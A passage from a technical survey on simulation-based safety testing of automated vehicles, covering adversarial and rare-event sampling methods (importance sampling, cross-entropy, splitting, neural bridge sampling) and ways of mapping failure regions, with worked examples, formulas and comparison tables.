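The summary was only partly successful, since the first three patterns explained just 40 percent of the variation in noise along the road. The typical sequences also revealed a flaw in the search. A collision required the noise to shift the other vehicle's perceived position to the left, but the agent had also learned to shift it to the right beforehand, for no benefit. The three clusters describe the failures that adaptive stress testing found in one scenario, and the truck may also fail in other ways.

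### Making samples repel one another

Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Particles to Perils*, build variety into the search itself. Their tool, PToP, chooses where other road users start, and a separate program then steers them during the run. PToP first generates random starting layouts and picks the one farthest from any layout already run. It then adjusts the positions and headings of the five most dangerous road users, which it treats as particles. Particle i moves in the direction

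φ(xᵢ) = (1/N) Σⱼ [k(xⱼ, xᵢ) τgⱼ + β∇k(xⱼ, xᵢ)],

where N is the number of particles, k is larger for particles that are closer together, gⱼ is the direction in which the predicted danger rises fastest at particle j, and the gradient ∇ is taken with respect to xⱼ. The first term pulls particles towards danger and the second pushes them apart, with τ and β setting the strength of each. When the researchers raised τ from 1 to 5, the particles collapsed into one place. A small neural network predicts the danger and learns from near misses as well as collisions, because collisions alone are too rare to train it.

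The particles are road users within one scenario, so their repulsion spreads traffic around the car. Variety between scenarios comes largely from picking starting layouts that are far apart. Picking them at random instead reduced the average distance between failing scenarios to about the level of earlier methods.

The experiment tested Apollo, an open-source driving system, with 400 runs on each of four simulated maps, and was repeated four times. On a rural map, the new method found violations involving traffic from 80 percent of the possible starting points, compared with 56 to 75 percent for three earlier methods. The average distance between failing scenarios rose less, from at most 0.291 with the earlier methods to 0.319, out of a maximum of 1. Both measures describe where the traffic started, so two scenarios that are far apart can still expose the same fault.

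### Why a count of failures is not a failure rate

The truck crashed in none of the random runs, 3 percent of the diffusion runs and 95 percent of the adaptive stress testing runs. All three methods tested the same truck under the same assumed noise, but only the random runs measure how often it would crash. By the 3/n rule, they put an upper bound of 0.15 percent on the failure probability. The other two percentages depend on how well each search had learned to cause crashes. While tuning adaptive stress testing, Warner and colleagues saw the share of runs with a collision vary from 3 to 100 percent, depending only on the search settings.

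A better search therefore makes the same system look worse. On the rural map, Apollo broke a safety rule in 30.1 percent of runs with PToP, compared with 24.0, 24.6 and 26.1 percent with the three earlier methods. Liang and colleagues correctly present the increase as evidence that their search is better.

The gap is wider for aircraft. Lee and colleagues made 2,000 attempts to find a collision in each encounter, and found at least one in 18 percent of encounters. In simulations of six million encounters from the same traffic model, with a later version of ACAS X, the probability of a near mid-air collision was about one in 5,700.

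Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, criticise published evaluations that report failure rates without evidence that these reflect real driving. They also report that DoppelTest, a tool that fills a simulated road with copies of the driving system under test, generated 330 scenarios, of which 52 ended in accidents, but only four of the 52 were distinct. The rest repeated those four with changes to objects irrelevant to how the car should drive. A manual review of 192 accidents generated by another tool, AV-Fuzzer, found that other vehicles had caused 151. Counting these against the system penalises it for crashes it may have been unable to avoid.

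In the invented cut-in example, region A fills 4 percent of the space, so a search starting from random tests would find it after about 25 runs. If the search then stayed there, about 97 percent of 1,000 runs would fail. Fixing region A would remove every failure the search had found, but would lower the failure probability only from 5.1 to 5.0 in 100,000, because almost all the risk is in region B.

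Searches that move towards ever more dangerous scenarios also rely on the assumption that a system which passes a difficult test will pass easier ones. Li and colleagues tested this assumption on eight open driving systems, and five violated it. In the types of scenario where this happened, 1.7 to 7.3 percent of tests were failures in an easier version of a scenario the system had already passed. Results can also depend on how a run begins. Apollo needed 26 m more to stop when it started at 27.5 m/s than when it slowed through that speed while braking from 30 m/s. A search limited to extreme conditions could miss both kinds of fault.

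A crash that the system could have avoided is a fault, however the testers found it. Testers can answer much of the criticism by grouping duplicates, removing unavoidable crashes and reporting how likely each remaining failure is. Warner and colleagues partly did all three. Differential stress testing can also show that a new version fails where the old one did not, without estimating a failure rate for either.

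To estimate a failure rate from a search, testers have to know how likely the search was to choose each test and correct for it. Li and colleagues accept importance sampling because it makes this correction, weighting each outcome by how much more or less often the test would occur in real operation than in the search.

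## Scoring sampled scenarios: pass rates and failure probabilities

The simplest points-based score, also used in ISO 34502, is the pass rate, the share of tests the system passed. Like the failure rate, it depends on how the tests were chosen. The car with failure regions A and B would pass about 96 percent of evenly spread cut-ins, but would most likely pass all of 1,000 cut-ins drawn from real traffic.

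Testers also pick scenarios by hand, from accident reports, standards and experience. If they pick 50 cut-ins and ten lie in region A, the pass rate is 80 percent. Adding 50 easy cut-ins raises it to 90 percent. The pass rate therefore depends more on the choice of scenarios than on the car, though it can still be used to compare two versions of the software on the same list. That comparison becomes less reliable as the list is reused. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) warn in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that repeated testing on a small fixed set often leads to overfitting, so good results don't carry over to other situations. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) note in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* that fixed tests such as those of Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, worked well for airbags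 and seat belts but are less effective for complex software.

The failure rate of a search algorithm has the same problem, which Wu and colleagues avoid by using a surrogate model. After the search, they train a neural network on the completed runs and use it to predict the outcome of every scenario on a fine grid. The score is the share of these scenarios predicted to fail. This estimates the volume share even if the search sampled scenarios unevenly, provided the predictions are also accurate where the search ran few tests.

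For the car in the example, region A accounts for nearly all of the volume share but only 2 percent of the failure probability. To get a failure probability from evenly spread runs, the testers have to weight each failure by how often it occurs in traffic.

### Importance sampling

Suppose the testers draw scenarios from a proposal distribution with density q(x) instead of the exposure density f(x). Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the failure probability unchanged:

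p = ∫ I(x) f(x) dx = ∫ I(x) [f(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx.

The right-hand side is the average of I(x)w(x) over tests drawn from q, where w(x) = f(x)/q(x) is the *weight* of scenario x. The testers can therefore estimate p from n runs as

p̂ = (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) w(xᵢ).

Only failing runs add to the failure estimate, each by its weight. If the proposal distribution produces a scenario a thousand times as often as it occurs in traffic, a failure in that scenario has a weight of 1/1000.

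The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible samples from the proposal is exactly p, for any number of runs. This requires q(x) to be above zero wherever the system fails and f(x) is above zero. The proposal can exclude scenarios that the system passes, but if it also excludes region B, the estimate leaves out B's contribution to p.

Unbiased estimates can still be very imprecise. The variance of p̂ is

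(1/n) (E_q[I(x) w(x)²] − p²),

where E_q is the average over tests drawn from q. To reach a relative standard error of ε, the testers need

n = (1/ε²) (E_q[I(x) w(x)²]/p² − 1)

runs. If q equals f, every weight is 1 and the formula reduces to the familiar 100/p for an error of 10 percent. For the car in the example, that is 1.96 million runs.

### Five proposals for the same car

If the tests are evenly spread, the weight of a failure is its region's exposure divided by the region's share of the space. In region A that is 0.000001/0.04 = 0.000025, and in region B it is 0.00005/0.001 = 0.05. The average that determines the variance is then

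E_q[I w²] = 0.04 × 0.000025² + 0.001 × 0.05² ≈ 0.0000025,

of which region B supplies all but a hundred-thousandth. Dividing by p² gives about 961, so a 10 percent error takes 100 × (961 − 1), or about 96,000 runs. Some 3,840 of them would fail in A and only 96 in B, but those 96 make up 98 percent of the estimate.

Other proposals do much better or much worse:

| Tests drawn from | Tests that fail | Weight of a failure in B | Runs for a 10% relative standard error |
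|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure distribution | 0.005% | 1 | 1.96 million |
| Uniform distribution | 4.1% | 0.05 | 96,000 |
| Region A (95%) and uniform (5%) | 95% | 1 | 1.92 million |
| A box around B (50%) and uniform (50%) | 7% | 0.001 | 1,800 |
| Exposure distribution restricted to failures | 100% | 0.000051 | 1 |

The proposal that concentrates on region A makes the car fail in 95 percent of tests, but it needs almost as many runs as sampling from traffic because it reaches region B only once in 20,000 runs, the same rate as traffic. A high failure rate therefore doesn't show that a proposal is good. The box in the fourth row covers gaps of 35 to 50 m and cars that are 6.5 to 8.5 m/s slower. It is ten times the size of region B but still cuts the number of runs a thousandfold, so testers need only a rough idea of where B is.

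The last row is the ideal proposal,

q*(x) = I(x) f(x)/p.

The ideal sampling distribution for importance sampling draws only scenarios that fail, in proportion to their probability in real operation. Every weight then equals the failure probability p, so one run gives the exact answer. Nobody can use this distribution directly because it requires knowing p and every failing scenario in advance, but adaptive methods try to approximate it.

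For the two rows that combine proposals, the weighting method matters. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) divide f(x) by the average density of all the proposals rather than the density of the one that produced the test, which provably lowers the variance. In the fourth row, this gives a failure in B a weight of about 0.001 whichever half of the mixture produced it, while dividing by the uniform density alone would give it a weight of 0.05.

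They also describe a safeguard called defensive importance sampling, which includes the exposure distribution in the mixture. If half of the tests come from it, q(x) is at least half of f(x) everywhere, so no weight can exceed 2. The testers then need at most about twice as many runs as with plain sampling, however bad the rest of the mixture is.

Testers don't know the variance, so they estimate it from the same runs. With 1,000 evenly spread runs, there is a 37 percent chance that none lands in region B, in which case both the estimate and its standard error are far too low. The usual confidence interval relies on a large sample and doesn't reveal this problem. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an importance sampling estimator that guarantees, for a finite number of runs, that the error stays within a given limit at a given confidence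 level.

### Adapting the proposal

The cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein introduced, learns a proposal from the tests themselves. The testers choose a family of distributions q_θ, such as bell curves with adjustable centres and widths, and then repeat four steps:

1. Run a batch of tests drawn from the current proposal. The first batch can come from the exposure distribution.
2. Rank the runs by the safety metric and set a provisional threshold that the worst few percent fail. If at least that many runs fail by the real criterion, use the real threshold.
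3. Choose the θ that maximises Σ w(xᵢ) log q_θ(xᵢ) over the runs that fail the current threshold.
4. Draw the next batch from the new proposal.

Once the proposal produces enough real failures, the testers draw a final set of tests from it and calculate p̂. Step 3 makes the proposal as similar to the ideal one as the chosen family allows. The testers need the provisional thresholds because early batches usually contain no real failures to learn from.

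The application to automated vehicles began with single manoeuvres. Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, simulated a car with adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking. They used the Safety Pilot recordings to model how slower cars move into the lane ahead. They described each lane change by the other car's speed, the gap and the time to collision. The method learned to sample more dangerous values of the gap and the time to collision.

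The best shift depended on the failure criterion. For conflicts, in which the car came within 30 feet of the other car's rear bumper, the method mainly shortened the gaps. For crashes, it mainly shortened the times to collision, because the emergency brake reacts to time to collision.

Estimating the conflict rate to within 20 percent, with 80 percent confidence, took 364 runs instead of 5,900. That is 16 times fewer, or about four times fewer when the ten batches of 100 runs used to train the proposal are included. The headline speedup over simulated naturalistic driving is much larger, at 2,000 to 20,000 times, because it is measured in miles rather than runs. The recordings contained one relevant lane change every 7.6 miles, and the simulation skipped the driving in between. For conflicts, skipping those miles accounts for a factor of about 170 in the speedup.

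The gain was larger for crashes, which happened about once in 150,000 lane changes, judging by the published mileage. The accelerated test needed 4,020 miles instead of 47.1 million. If each of its runs was about as long as in the conflict test, importance sampling itself reduced the testing needed by a factor of about 70.

### Hundreds of parameters

O'Kelly and colleagues applied the cross-entropy method to a whole driving system in traffic. They simulated six vehicles on a 2 km stretch of Interstate 80 in California, with about 500 parameters. Of these, 404 were weights in the neural network that drove the other five vehicles, and varying them made those vehicles drive more or less aggressively. In scenarios sampled from the learned proposal, the other vehicles boxed in the car under test, and those behind it drove 20 percent faster.

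Importance sampling becomes unreliable with so many parameters, because each sample's importance weight is a product of many ratios. Suppose a proposal shifts each of 500 independent, normally distributed parameters by a tenth of a standard deviation. The importance weights still average 1, but their mean square is e⁵, or about 150. With shifts of three tenths, it is e⁴⁵, or about 3 × 10¹⁹, and a few enormous weights would dominate any estimate. O'Kelly and colleagues therefore allowed the average of each network weight to move by at most 0.01.

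In the reported experiments, the method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling. This doesn't reduce the number of runs needed by the same factor, because the runs have unequal weights. For a version of the car that relied on laser scans, the variance of the estimate fell by a factor of 2 to 16, with the largest reductions for the rarest events.

| Sampling method | Estimated chance of a time to collision below 0.14 s, per 100,000 runs |
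|---|---|
| Plain, 1.3 million runs | 1.2 ± 0.3 |
| Plain, 100,000 runs | 2.0 ± 1.4 |
| Cross-entropy, 100,000 runs | 2.0 ± 0.9 |

Based on these standard errors, plain sampling would have needed about 250,000 runs to match the cross-entropy estimate. This comparison leaves out the additional 500,000 runs used to learn the proposal, so for a single estimate the method used more runs than it saved. Learning the proposal for the second test took only 20,000 runs. That test used a camera-based car, whose simulations ran about 15 times slower, and the settings found for the laser-based car also worked for it.

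### Choosing when to interfere

Corso, Kim and colleagues learn a proposal that chooses each disturbance according to the current state. Unlike a proposal fixed at the start of a run, it can respond to what happens during the run. A run's weight is the product, over its time steps, of each disturbance's normal probability divided by its probability under the proposal. The probabilities of the simulator's own responses cancel out, so the testers need to know only how likely the disturbances are.

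The best probability for sampling a disturbance at each step depends on how much that disturbance changes the chance of failure. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses past runs to estimate v(s), the chance of eventual failure from state s. It then multiplies the normal probability of each disturbance by v(s′)/v(s), where s′ is the state the disturbance leads to, so a disturbance that doubles the chance of failure becomes twice as likely to be sampled.

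They tried this on a small grid world, in which a simulated agent had to reach a destination without entering lava. The agent failed in about 0.4 percent of episodes. Their method took an average of 552 episodes to settle on that value, compared with 19,306 for plain sampling. Its episodes were about four times as long, so it used about one-ninth as many simulated time steps.

Almost every moment on a road is uneventful, and changing the traffic's behaviour in those moments only makes the weights more variable. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) trained simulated vehicles to depart from normal driving only occasionally, and to choose when to do so and with which manoeuvre. Whenever the traffic behaves normally, the ratio for that step is 1 and the weight doesn't change. The estimate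 remains unbiased, and the test needs far fewer miles.

Learning algorithms have trouble finding the few safety-critical moments among thousands of others. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature*, made training practical by removing the states that were not critical to safety from the training data. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's centre for testing automated vehicles, this removes the long stretches in which everyone behaves as expected and keeps moments such as another driver running a red light.

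A real vehicle running Autoware drove on highway and urban test tracks, responding to simulated traffic. The evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. Zhao, Lam and colleagues had reported a similar range of speedups seven years earlier, but only for one kind of lane change with three parameters.

### Multiplying conditional probabilities

Splitting avoids the weights altogether. Like subset simulation, it approaches the failure through a series of less severe events. If L₁ to L_K are successively stricter thresholds for the safety metric m(x), and L_K is the failure threshold, then

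p = P(m < L₁) × P(m < L₂ | m < L₁) × … × P(m < L_K | m < L_{K−1}),

where low values of m are dangerous. In the adaptive version that Norden and colleagues use, the testers start with N runs from the exposure distribution and discard a fixed share of the safest. The metric at the cut becomes the first threshold, and the share of runs that remains estimates the first probability. The testers replace the discarded scenarios with copies of the remaining ones and change the copies at random. An acceptance rule, known as Markov chain Monte Carlo, keeps them distributed as in real traffic, but only among scenarios beyond the threshold. The process repeats until the threshold reaches failure.

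For the car in the example, five stages would be enough: four with a probability of one in ten and a last one with a probability of 0.51. If the samples within each stage were independent, the relative variance would be the sum of (1 − P)/(PN) over the stages, or about 37/N. A relative error of 10 percent would then take N = 3,700 runs per stage, or 18,500 in all, compared with 1.96 million for plain sampling. In practice, more runs are needed because the samples descend from the same few survivors and are therefore correlated. The metric also has to guide the samples towards both failure regions. If cut-ins around region B score as safe until the tracking fault appears, splitting doesn't help find that region.

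Norden and colleagues point out that the relative variance grows with log(1/p), whereas for plain sampling it grows with 1/p. They tested OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system, on simulated highways and estimated one failure every 1,250 miles, using about a hundredth as many simulations as plain sampling. At that rate, the 10 million miles that OpenPilot had driven on real roads would have included about 8,000 failures. Drivers supervise the system and would have prevented many of these failures from becoming accidents, so its road record can't confirm or refute the estimate.

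### Neural bridge sampling

Splitting works poorly if the failure region has an awkward shape, because small random changes then rarely land inside it. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replace the hard thresholds with a gradual preference for dangerous scenarios. Stage k samples in proportion to

f(x) exp(−βₖ d(x)),

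where d(x) is how far the run stayed from failing, and zero if it failed. At β = 0 this is the exposure distribution, and as β grows it approaches the ideal proposal q*. The probability again comes from a chain of ratios, this time between the total masses of neighbouring distributions. Samples from both neighbours contribute to each ratio, which is the "bridge".

The sampler also proposes moves using the gradient of the safety metric, which is the direction in which danger rises fastest. This requires a simulator that supplies gradients, or a surrogate model that approximates them. A neural network warps the space so that each distribution resembles a bell curve, which makes it easier to explore.

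Sinha and colleagues gave every method the same total number of simulator runs, between 50,000 and 100,000 depending on the problem, so the results account for the runs a method uses to adapt. The table gives the typical relative error, calculated as the square root of the published mean-square errors over ten trials.

| System | Failure probability | Plain sampling | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
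|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket landing, first design | 2.3 in 100,000 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket landing, second design | 24 in 100,000 | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Neural network driving a car up a hill | 1.6 in 100,000 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Racing agent that uses an attention mechanism | 2.5 in 100,000 | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing agent that uses a learned world model | 0.95 in 100,000 | 98% | 90% | 35% |

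Plain sampling would need about a hundred times as many runs to match this precision for the first rocket, but only two to three times as many for the hill-climbing car. Splitting did worse than plain sampling on the car because the failure region is thin and sharply curved. Other researchers had formally verified the car's controller for starts from rest, but Sinha and colleagues found the failures by adding a tiny random starting speed.

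A failure probability can show a difference in risk that an average misses. The two racing agents had almost equal mean scores, 903 and 899, but the agent with the higher mean was between two and three times as likely to do extremely badly. Plain sampling couldn't distinguish the two agents at the lowest scores.

In theory, the advantage over plain sampling is proportional to 1/(p (log p)²), so it is about 36 times as large at a failure probability of one in 100,000 as at one in 1,000. For common failures, the overhead is not worth it. On a simple test function, plain sampling was more efficient for probabilities above about one in 1,000.

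### Recent methods and industrial use

Research in 2025 and 2026 has focused on systems that fail in several separate ways. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, observe that samples in subset simulation can get trapped near one failure region, which makes the estimate inaccurate. They redefine the method's intermediate stages so that each keeps samples in several directions from the centre of the space. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines subset simulation with adaptive importance sampling, which draws the samples for each stage from a proposal distribution. Outside vehicle testing, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) reports average gains of more than 800-fold for language-model outputs rarer than one in ten million.

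These speed-ups are hard to rank. Some studies count miles and others count runs, time steps or dangerous events, and not all include the work of learning the proposal. The speed-up also depends on how rare the failure is, so a method that gives a 10,000-fold speed-up on one system may give almost none on another.

Industry practitioners who took part in *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of research on testing driving systems, said they already use methods similar to subset simulation. They named the large number of scenario parameters as a key limitation. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) says that tests running the actual driving software must use importance sampling or splitting, because processing millions of samples takes too long even on a computing cluster.

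### Do scores ignore how parameters interact?

Wu and colleagues object that points-based methods ignore the correlation between parameters. This is true of raw counts, which don't show that the car fails only at certain combinations of gap and speed, or how often those combinations occur in traffic.

A failure probability accounts for both which parameter combinations cause failures and how often those combinations occur. Each run tests a complete combination, so I(x) equals 1 for a fault that appears only when gap and speed take particular values together. The exposure density f(x) reflects how often those values occur together, provided that the testers fitted a joint distribution.

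Suppose 2 percent of cut-ins have a gap of 40 to 43 m, and in 1 percent the other car is slower by 7 to 8 m/s. If gap and speed difference were independent, 200 cut-ins in a million would fall in region B. The true number in the example is 50, perhaps because drivers who are that much slower usually wait for a longer gap. Testers who multiplied the two percentages would estimate the car's failure probability as 20.1 in 100,000 instead of 5.1.

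Published studies vary in how carefully they treat this. Zhao, Lam and colleagues checked their recordings and found that the time to collision depended on the other car's speed but hardly on the gap, so they modelled gap and time to collision as independent at any given speed. O'Kelly and colleagues estimated how the 404 network weights vary together, but drew the vehicles' starting positions, angles and speeds from separate, assumed distributions. If drivers on that road keep longer distances at higher speeds, the objection applies to their probability estimate, because it doesn't account for that relationship.

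Even with a perfect joint distribution, a failure probability doesn't show where the failures lie. It would still be 5.1 in 100,000 if region B were at 90 m instead of 40 m, as long as traffic produced scenarios in that region equally often. The runs behind the estimate contain more information, if testers keep them. O'Kelly and colleagues rank the dangerous scenarios by how likely they are in ordinary traffic, so that engineers can start with the most common.

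Sinha and colleagues grouped the sampled failures with principal component analysis. Of the two rockets, the one that failed more often did so in a narrower range of wind conditions. One racing agent had two distinct kinds of failure, and the other had one. Engineers can use these groups to decide what to investigate, but the sampled failures don't show where a failure region ends or how much of the scenario space it fills.

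## Mapping failure regions

Suppose 1,000 evenly spread tests of the example car produce 41 failures, 40 in region A and one in region B. These results don't show where the car starts to fail between a passing test and the failing test next to it, or whether the lone failure belongs to a region of its own. To draw a map, testers have to make assumptions about the scenarios they did not run, such as that neighbouring failures belong together, that the boundary is smooth, or that each region is roughly a box.

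### Clustering the failures

Mullins (2018), in *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, mapped the behaviour of unmanned underwater vehicles. Autonomy on such vehicles was advancing faster than US military test ranges could evaluate it, according to Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2017), in *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet*. In a simple example from the 2018 dissertation, a vehicle has to visit a waypoint and then return to a recovery point, and the testers vary the position of one obstacle. The vehicle can reach both points, only the waypoint, only the recovery point or neither, which gives four *performance modes*. The mapping has three steps:

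1. Sort the runs into performance modes by their scores. If the scores are continuous, an algorithm called mean shift finds the values around which they gather.
2. Within each mode, group scenarios that lie close together in the scenario space. Mullins used DBSCAN, an algorithm that joins points with enough neighbours inside a set radius and labels isolated points as noise.
3. For each scenario, find the nearest one with a different outcome. If the two are close enough, the boundary runs between them, and they form a *boundary pair*.

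Engineers can replay both halves of a boundary pair and see which small change made the vehicle fail. They don't have to guess the number or shape of the regions in advance, but they do have to choose DBSCAN's radius. If both ranges in the cut-in example are scaled to a length of 1, regions A and B are 0.1 apart, and a radius well above that could join them into one region. With a smaller radius, DBSCAN would label the lone failure in B as noise because it has no failing neighbours, even though it represents 98 percent of the car's failure probability.

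More tests near the boundary make the grouping more reliable. Mullins argues that tests are wasted where the system almost surely succeeds or almost surely fails. One of his search rules gives each candidate test x the priority

σ_K(x)^g · d_K(x)^v,

where σ_K is the variation in outcome among the nearest completed tests, d_K is their average distance from x, and g and v set the balance between the two. The priority is high where neighbouring tests disagree and where there are few of them. On artificial functions with known boundaries, this rule did better than both evenly spread tests and an established adaptive method. The Navy's Keyport test facility later used scenarios found in this way for trials with a real vehicle.

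### Fitting a boundary

A classifier gives a prediction for every scenario in the space, including those far from any tested scenario. In *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues (2019) simulated a car approaching the end of a traffic jam in a tight bend. The car braked when its radar detected the last vehicle in the jam. They varied the car's speed (40 to 70 km/h), that vehicle's speed (5 to 20 km/h) and the width of the radar's field of view (10 to 25 degrees), and recorded only whether the car crashed.

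They trained a Gaussian process classifier on the results. It fits a smooth function to the completed tests and converts the function's value at each point into a crash probability. The boundary is the surface where that probability is 50 percent. In one pair of nearly identical runs, the car crashed with a field of view of 11.4 degrees and stopped in time with 13.3 degrees. The classifier placed the boundary between them, at 12.25 degrees.

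The boundary moved when Batsch and colleagues used different tests. They drew 100 runs at random and another 100 by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the values of each parameter evenly over its range. The two boundaries differed by up to 4.5 units, counting 1 km/h or 1 degree as one unit. With 1,000 runs in each set, the largest difference fell to 1.25 units, about 4 percent of the range of the car's speed. Region B in the cut-in example spans only about 3 percent of the range in each direction, so an error of this size could erase it. Agreement between the two boundaries doesn't prove that they are in the right place, because both came from the same type of classifier.

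The classifier was least certain near the edges of the space, where tests lay on only one side. Its computing time grows with the cube of the number of tests, so ten times as many tests take about a thousand times as long to process.

Tests spread out in advance mostly land far from the boundary. *Active Learning Optimization for Boundary Identification Using Machine Learning-Assisted Method* (Ryu and Wei, 2022) instead chooses each new test close to the current estimate of the boundary and where the classifier is uncertain. On path-planning software for automated driving, the resulting classifier was considerably more accurate than one trained on random or Latin hypercube samples.

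A classifier also needs examples of both outcomes, which is a problem if failures are rare. *Probabilistic Metamodels for an Efficient Characterization of Complex Driving Scenarios* (2021) describes an alternative in which testers model the safety metric itself and run the tests where they predict it will equal the threshold. It also notes that finding a boundary requires accurate predictions over much more of the space than finding a single failure does. Moss and colleagues' model of the runway detector is also a Gaussian process, and it yields a failure probability as well.

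### Splitting the space into cells

Irregular regions are hard to measure, so Wu and colleagues approximate each failure region with a box that has one range per parameter. The boxes come from the same tree that guides their search.

After a first batch of random tests, the search repeats a cycle. It splits the scenario space into a more dangerous and a less dangerous part, judging by the tests so far, then splits those parts again, and so on. The result is a tree of ever smaller cells. The search then works down the tree to pick promising cells, runs new tests inside them, and rebuilds the tree with the results. The priority of a cell B inside a larger cell A is

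V · E + c · ln(ρ_A/ρ_B).

V is high if the tests in B were dangerous. E is high if the surrogate models predict the results in B less accurately than those in A. ρ_A and ρ_B are the densities of completed tests in A and B, so the last term favours cells with few tests, and c sets how strongly.

On its own, this rule would concentrate tests in the middle of a failure region, where danger is greatest. Wu and colleagues therefore add a bonus to V for every cell that contains both passing and failing tests, since the boundary must run through it. The size of the bonus depends on the two tests closest to the threshold, one on either side:

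bonus = ½ [√sin(πu/2) + √sin(πv/2)].

Here u is the distance from the threshold to the mildest failure, as a fraction of the largest possible distance on that side, and v is the corresponding fraction for the most dangerous pass. In the cut-in test, where failures start at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, a cell whose closest results are 0.9 and 0.6 gets a bonus of 0.73. After further tests produce 0.81 and 0.79, the bonus drops to 0.21, and the search moves on to boundaries it has located less precisely.

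Early on, the bonus could keep the search at the first boundary it finds. Wu and colleagues prevent this by randomly ignoring the bonus, with a probability that starts near 1 and falls to zero as tests accumulate.

### When to stop

Wu and colleagues stop the search when a surrogate model can predict the results of tests it has not seen. The surrogate is a neural network that takes a bird's-eye picture of the vehicles' paths as input. It trains on every completed test, which leaves none for checking it, so they train a second copy on part of the data and check that copy instead.

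A random choice of check tests would contain too many failures, because the search looks for failures. Wu and colleagues divide the scenario space into a regular grid of equal cells, separate from the tree, and reserve one test from each cell that contains any. The search stops when two conditions hold:

- The reserved tests occupy at least 80 percent of the grid cells.
- The second network's F₂ score on the reserved tests is at least 0.9.

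The F₂ score combines precision P, the share of predicted failures that are real, with recall R, the share of real failures that the network predicts:

F₂ = 5PR / (4P + R).

The score weights recall more heavily than precision because a missed failure is worse than a false alarm. A network with perfect precision needs 88 percent recall to score 0.9, while one with perfect recall can score 0.9 even if more than a third of the failures it predicts are false.

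In the cut-in test, Wu and colleagues checked both stopping conditions after 500 runs and then every 250 runs. The F₂ score, which was based only on the tests the search chose, passed 0.9 several times early on, while predictions for the whole space were still poor. Using that score alone would have stopped the search too early. With the coverage condition, the search continued until 2,750 runs, when the network had also become accurate over the whole space.

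The coverage condition becomes impractical as parameters are added. With ten intervals per parameter, three parameters give 1,000 cells and ten parameters give 10 billion, so the search would then need at least 8 billion runs. Wu and colleagues tried the rule only on the cut-in scenario. Their other two experiments ran for a fixed number of tests. These used mathematical functions, which have no vehicle paths for the network to learn from.

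### From failing points to boxes

The tree records which cells were split from the same larger cell. Wu and colleagues use this to turn failing tests into boxes:

1. Keep the failing tests and the cells that contain them, and drop all passing tests.
2. In each remaining cell, draw the smallest box that contains its failures. Its sides run from the lowest to the highest value of each parameter.
3. Merge the boxes of sibling cells, meaning cells split from the same parent.
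4. Merge any boxes that overlap in every parameter.

Each final box is easy to read as a list of ranges, and its volume is the product of their lengths. But step 1 discards the passing tests, so a merged box can cover scenarios that the system handled safely.

If the tree placed regions A and B of the example car in sibling cells, step 3 would merge them, although they don't touch. The merged box would take up 8 percent of the scenario space, covering gaps of 30 to 60 m and cars 7 to 15 m/s slower. The car fails in about half of that box. An engineer looking at the map would see a single region and might not learn about the tracking fault in region B.

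### How accurate the boxes were

To check the cut-in map, Wu and colleagues also ran a full grid of 30 values for each of the three parameters. This took 27,000 runs, about ten times as many as their search used. The search used 900 tests on the two-dimensional mathematical function, whose failure regions are two discs, and 30,000 on the four-dimensional one, whose failure regions are four balls.

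They measured accuracy with an overlap score. For a single region, it is

½ (overlap / reference region + overlap / boxes found),

with every term measured as a volume. It averages the share of the reference region that the boxes cover and the share of the boxes that lies inside the reference region. A perfect match scores 1.

| Method | Two dimensions | Cut-in, three dimensions | Four dimensions |
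|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.965 | 0.911 | 0.845 |
| Without the boundary bonus | 0.950 | 0.876 | 0.840 |
| Same tests, grouped with Gaussian distributions | 0.765 | 0.626 | 0.739 |
| Random tests, grouped with Gaussian distributions | 0.719 | 0.629 | no regions found |

Most of the improvement over the baselines comes from how the method turns points into boxes. With the same tests, it scored 0.911 on the cut-in, while grouping the points with Gaussian distributions scored 0.626. The boundary bonus added less to the overlap, but it improved the position of the cut-in region. A separate score, which measures how close the centre of each box is to the centre of the true region, rose from 0.778 to 0.911.

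In four dimensions, random testing found too few failures to map any region. Wu and colleagues state that the failure regions fill 4.15 in 100,000 of that space, but their formula gives three times as much. The function exceeds the threshold of 0.8 within a distance of 2.0 of each of its four peaks, and four balls of that radius fill about 12 in 100,000 of a cube with sides of 40. At that rate, about four of 30,000 random tests would fail. The failure regions were still hard to find, though not quite as hard as the published figure suggests.

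### Boxes around round regions

The overlap score doesn't measure how much safe space the boxes cover, and this weakness affects the two mathematical functions most. Wu and colleagues describe the reference regions as boxes too, with a lower and an upper limit for each parameter. A method that draws a perfect box around a disc-shaped failure region therefore scores 1, even though the corners of the box are safe.

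The excess grows quickly with the number of parameters because a box in higher dimensions has more corners, which take up more of its volume.

| Parameters | Volume of the box compared with the ball inside it | Share of the box that fails |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.27 times | 79% |
| 3 | 1.9 times | 52% |
| 4 | 3.2 times | 31% |
| 6 | 12 times | 8% |
| 10 | 400 times | 0.25% |

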